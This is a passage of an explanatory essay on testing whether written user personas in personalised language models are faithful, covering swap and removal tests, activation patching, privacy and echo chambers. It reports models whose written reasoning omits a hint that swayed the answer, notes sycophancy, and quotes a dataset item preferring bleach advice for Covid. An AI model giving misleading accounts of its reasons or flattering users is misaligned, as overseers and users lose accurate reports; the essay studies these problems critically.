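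Behaviour can also depend on things the description leaves out. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* argues that language models act on personas that fit the behaviour already in their context, even though developers train them to keep to a helpful and harmless persona. Suppose Priya deletes the line about jokes when the conversation already contains six joking emails. Those emails are still evidence about how the next one should sound, so starting a new conversation would test her correction more fairly.

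The same problem affects an assistant that keeps the user's writing samples alongside the description, the setup in which PROSE worked best. Whenever the user changes the description, the assistant could search the samples and drop or label any that conflict with the new version.

### Changing the text to see what happens

Reading a description more closely won't show whether it is faithful. The useful tests change the text and look at the behaviour:

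- **Edit it.** Change one statement. The behaviour it describes should change, and unrelated behaviour shouldn't.
- **Swap it.** Use somebody else's description. The behaviour should now suit that person.
- **Remove it.** The behaviour should go back to the system's default.
- **Predict from it.** Ask someone who has read only the description what the system will do, then check.

A language model's output varies from one run to the next, so each test needs several drafts from both versions. If Priya changes her sign-off and the next email is also shorter, that could be chance.

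Swapping is informative because a description can improve behaviour without being about the right person. We can split the improvement into two parts:

(own description − no description) = (own description − someone else's) + (someone else's − no description)

Each term is the system's score with that text in the prompt. Suppose the system picks the answer a person prefers 50% of the time with no description, 55% with a stranger's description and 65% with the person's own. Their own description raises the score by 15 points, but a stranger's raises it by 5, so only the other 10 show that the system is using what the description records about that person in particular.

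Tang and colleagues ran this test on the shared model, trained with many people's personas. On divergent questions, a wrong persona made the model much worse at picking the preferred answer. On personal questions, which were specific to each person, a wrong persona worked nearly as well as the right one. Tang and colleagues suggest that the inferred personas didn't cover everything a person might want. Another possible reason is that people want similar things from answers to personal questions. The models trained on one person also got better at other people's personal questions, which supports the second explanation.

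Descriptions also added less on personal questions. In a related experiment, Tang and colleagues tested the shared model on subjects left out of its training, such as diet. With GPT-4's personas, it picked the preferred answer 64% of the time on divergent questions and 61% on personal ones. A version trained and tested without descriptions scored 52% and 55%. The version with descriptions therefore scored 12 points higher on divergent questions but only 6 points higher on personal ones.

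Even a wrong persona beat no persona. Tang and colleagues think this is because the prompts shared a lot of text, including an instruction to suit the answer to the person. They estimate that the GPT-4 personas of two different people shared about 52 words, or 98 with the instruction included. When they replaced the descriptions with meaningless labels, a wrong label did no better than no label. So if answers improve when a user turns the profile on, the user can't conclude that the profile is right about them.

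Tang and colleagues also wrote new descriptions of the same people from different examples. GPT-4's personas were the most robust to this change of the kinds of information they compared. This suggests that the shared model responded to the personas' meaning and not just their wording.

When the persona was removed, the shared model's personalisation scores returned to the baseline. Its written answers also became hard to tell apart from those of untuned Zephyr, against which it won 47% of comparisons. This is good evidence that Priya could turn such a profile off, but training can leave other changes behind. Scores on general tests of reasoning, safety and factual accuracy varied by up to 10% depending on whose persona was in the prompt. Removing the persona recovered most of the original performance on reasoning but made no significant difference to factual accuracy. The shared model did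 better than Zephyr on the factual tests, probably because it had learned from GPT-4's choices of the preferred answers, an influence that no user's description would mention.

The swapping tests measured the probability the model gave to finished answers, which Rezk and colleagues found to be a poor guide to what a system writes. The tests also replaced the whole description, but a user will usually want to change one line. A model might respond to the general impression of a persona and miss a single "don't". PROSE's results depended on the order of its components, which should not matter if the system is acting on what they mean.

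Prediction tests have given mixed results. Gemini could usually match Sorensen and colleagues' value profiles to the resulting predictions. But a reader of the selfish policy in Social Contract AI would not have expected the assistant's offers of medicine to depend heavily on an altruistic prior.

### Does the stated reason match the real one?

Researchers have also tested whether the reasoning that many recent models write before answering shows what influenced the answer. In a typical experiment, they add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model then picks C much more often, the hint has influenced it. Yet the model often leaves the hint out of its written reasoning and gives other grounds for choosing C. Written reasoning tends to show more reliably what influenced the answer when a problem is so hard that the model can't solve it without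 writing out the steps.

This suggests that it matters whether a system writes the description before acting and then relies on it. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the model stated the preference first and had to plan without the recordings, so a wrong statement could spoil the plan. By contrast, an assistant might draft emails from stored examples and separately write a profile for the user to read. Because that profile would only be an explanation of the assistant's behaviour, it could be entirely wrong without making the drafts worse. Nothing would then push the assistant to get the profile right, and correcting it would not change the drafts.

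Researchers can also look inside the model for the influence of a description. Poonia and Jain did this in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, for personas assigned to a model working on an objective task. They used activation patching, which means running a model on two versions of a prompt and copying some of its internal activity from the first run into the second. If the second run's answer shifts towards the first run's answer, the copied activity helped to produce the difference between them.

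Poonia and Jain found that early layers, which process each token separately, turn the words of the persona into a richer representation of their meaning. Attention layers in the middle of the model, which move information between tokens, then use that representation to shape the answer. This finding is stronger evidence that the text has an effect than any explanation the model could write. But the description is faithful only if the effect is also the one the text describes. If a line about Priya's job changes how well the assistant adds up the bill for compost, it has an effect that nobody reading it would expect.

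### Would people notice a mistake?

A correction helps only if several things go right:

chance of fixing an error = chance the person notices it × chance they correct it properly × chance the system follows the correction

If those chances were 60%, 90% and 80%, the person would fix only 43% of the errors.

Most of the evidence from users is about whether they agree with the text. Most people approved of the rules CLIPR wrote for them, and most approved of the process that produced their values cards, but neither study tested whether people would notice a false statement. Even with its rules, CLIPR did not clearly outperform other methods on unfamiliar tasks, so people can approve of a description that doesn't make the system noticeably better.

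Approval is a weak check because people easily accept vague descriptions of themselves. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. People often rate a personality description as accurate even when everyone has received the same one. Inferred personas contain many sentences that almost anyone would accept. For example, GPT-4's description of Ocasio-Cortez includes a preference for "comprehensive, factual responses", which few people would reject.

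Specific errors should be easier to catch. Tang and colleagues' dataset uses Ellen DeGeneres as its example of a vegan, though they note that she had given up veganism. Anyone who read such an error about themselves would probably correct it, and a date next to each statement would help them find others that were out of date.

Omissions are harder to spot. In Gröner and Chiou's study, the note that a user had shortened the summary was true, so a user reading it would have had no reason to object. People may not realise that a system also needs to know what length they want.

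There is better evidence that a system can follow a correction once someone has made it. Students who wrote their own personas found that the model Balepur and colleagues trained on personas gave advice that suited them better. Movva and colleagues also partly corrected the preference against refusals, but this required retraining, which a developer can do and a user usually can't.

A fuller test would add a few false statements to people's descriptions, count how many they found, and check whether the assistant's behaviour changed after the corrections. It should also count the true statements people delete, since someone may want to remove an accurate line that they find unflattering. That might be their right, but the description would then predict their choices less well.

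### What a written profile gives away

Tang and colleagues inferred personas by prompting models to guess what opinions a person might hold and what values they might support. GPT-4 did this from a few questions and preferred answers. It inferred that the user behind Serena Williams's questions was probably a coach, a sports speaker or a professional athlete, and that the user behind Ocasio-Cortez's was on the left. It placed Ian McKellen among older people but missed his activism in the queer community, probably because the sampled questions didn't touch on it. The contents of a profile can therefore depend on which few questions the system was given.

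Inferences like these could harm someone who isn't famous. A person who asks for low-sugar recipes and advice about foot care hasn't told the assistant that they have diabetes, but a profile might record it. A relative who shares the device could then read in seconds what would otherwise take effort and some luck to work out from months of conversations. Because the profile is text, the user can easily copy it to a new assistant, but someone else could copy it too.

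The usual reply is that an implicit profile holds the same information where nobody can see it. This reply is strong for systems that store what they learn in parameters or embeddings. *Reading Between the Prompts* found that a model's internal activity can contain a guess about the user's demographic group. The guess can still affect the model's answers, and the user can't object to it because they never see it.

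The reply is weaker when the alternative to a written profile is a folder of the person's own emails. The emails may contain all the evidence for a sensitive conclusion, but nobody has drawn it yet, and the person knows what they wrote. Writing a profile can also turn a faint statistical tendency into a definite claim. Recording that someone "has diabetes" is more serious than slightly favouring low-sugar recipes.

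Deleting a user's description may not delete everything the system has learned from them. Tang and colleagues trained their shared model on many people's choices, and they acknowledge that using personal data this way needs more scrutiny. They did not use differential privacy, a family of methods that guarantee a trained model would be almost the same if any one person's data had been left out. Without some such protection, traces of a user's choices could remain in the model after the description is deleted.

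The removal test can help decide what to store. Tang and colleagues' personas have one paragraph on the user's background and another on their preferences, and most of the sensitive guesses belong in the first. If the assistant works as well without the background paragraph, there is little reason to keep it. For example, Priya's assistant can use her usual sign-off without storing a guess about her age.

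### Descriptions that feed people what they agree with

An accurate description of someone's opinions can make an assistant worse. Tang and colleagues warn that personalisation can create an echo chamber, in which people receive only answers they already agree with, and increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It could also produce unsafe answers for people with extreme views.

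Their own dataset partly builds this in. The human checkers were told to assume that people prefer answers supporting their views, and not to consider that someone might want to understand the other side. In one worked example, about staying safe from Covid, the preferred answer mentioned sunlight and bleach and the rejected one recommended vaccination. The reason given was that the public figure concerned had talked about such methods, but a system that learned this preference perfectly would give dangerous advice.

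The assumption is also doubtful as an account of what people want. GPT-4 wrote, without consulting Ocasio-Cortez, that "merely factual or neutral responses may not be well-received" by her. A politician preparing for a debate might well want a neutral account of a strike, or the best case against her own position. Someone can prefer the answer that agrees with them when comparing two, and still object to a rule that every answer should agree with them.

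A written preference makes this rule visible and, unlike an embedding, has lines a user can delete. They could remove the line about a progressive viewpoint, keep the one about explaining why things happen, and ask about strikes again to check whether the slant had gone. Some of it might remain, because the model could still infer their politics from the conversation.

Users can't be the only safeguard, though, because many will be happy with a profile that flatters them. Tang and colleagues suggest leaving the persona out when a request doesn't call for personalisation, such as a question about objective facts. That works for the boiling point of water, but the question about strikes also asked for facts, and a persona changed which facts the model included and how it framed them. They also propose a hard limit on how far personalisation can move a model from its usual answers, perhaps using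 the kind of drift penalty developers already use in training. This limit would apply whatever the description contained, so it could also restrict harmless changes, such as writing in Priya's style. Movva and colleagues' approach is more selective, because readable features let them personalise formatting without personalising politics.
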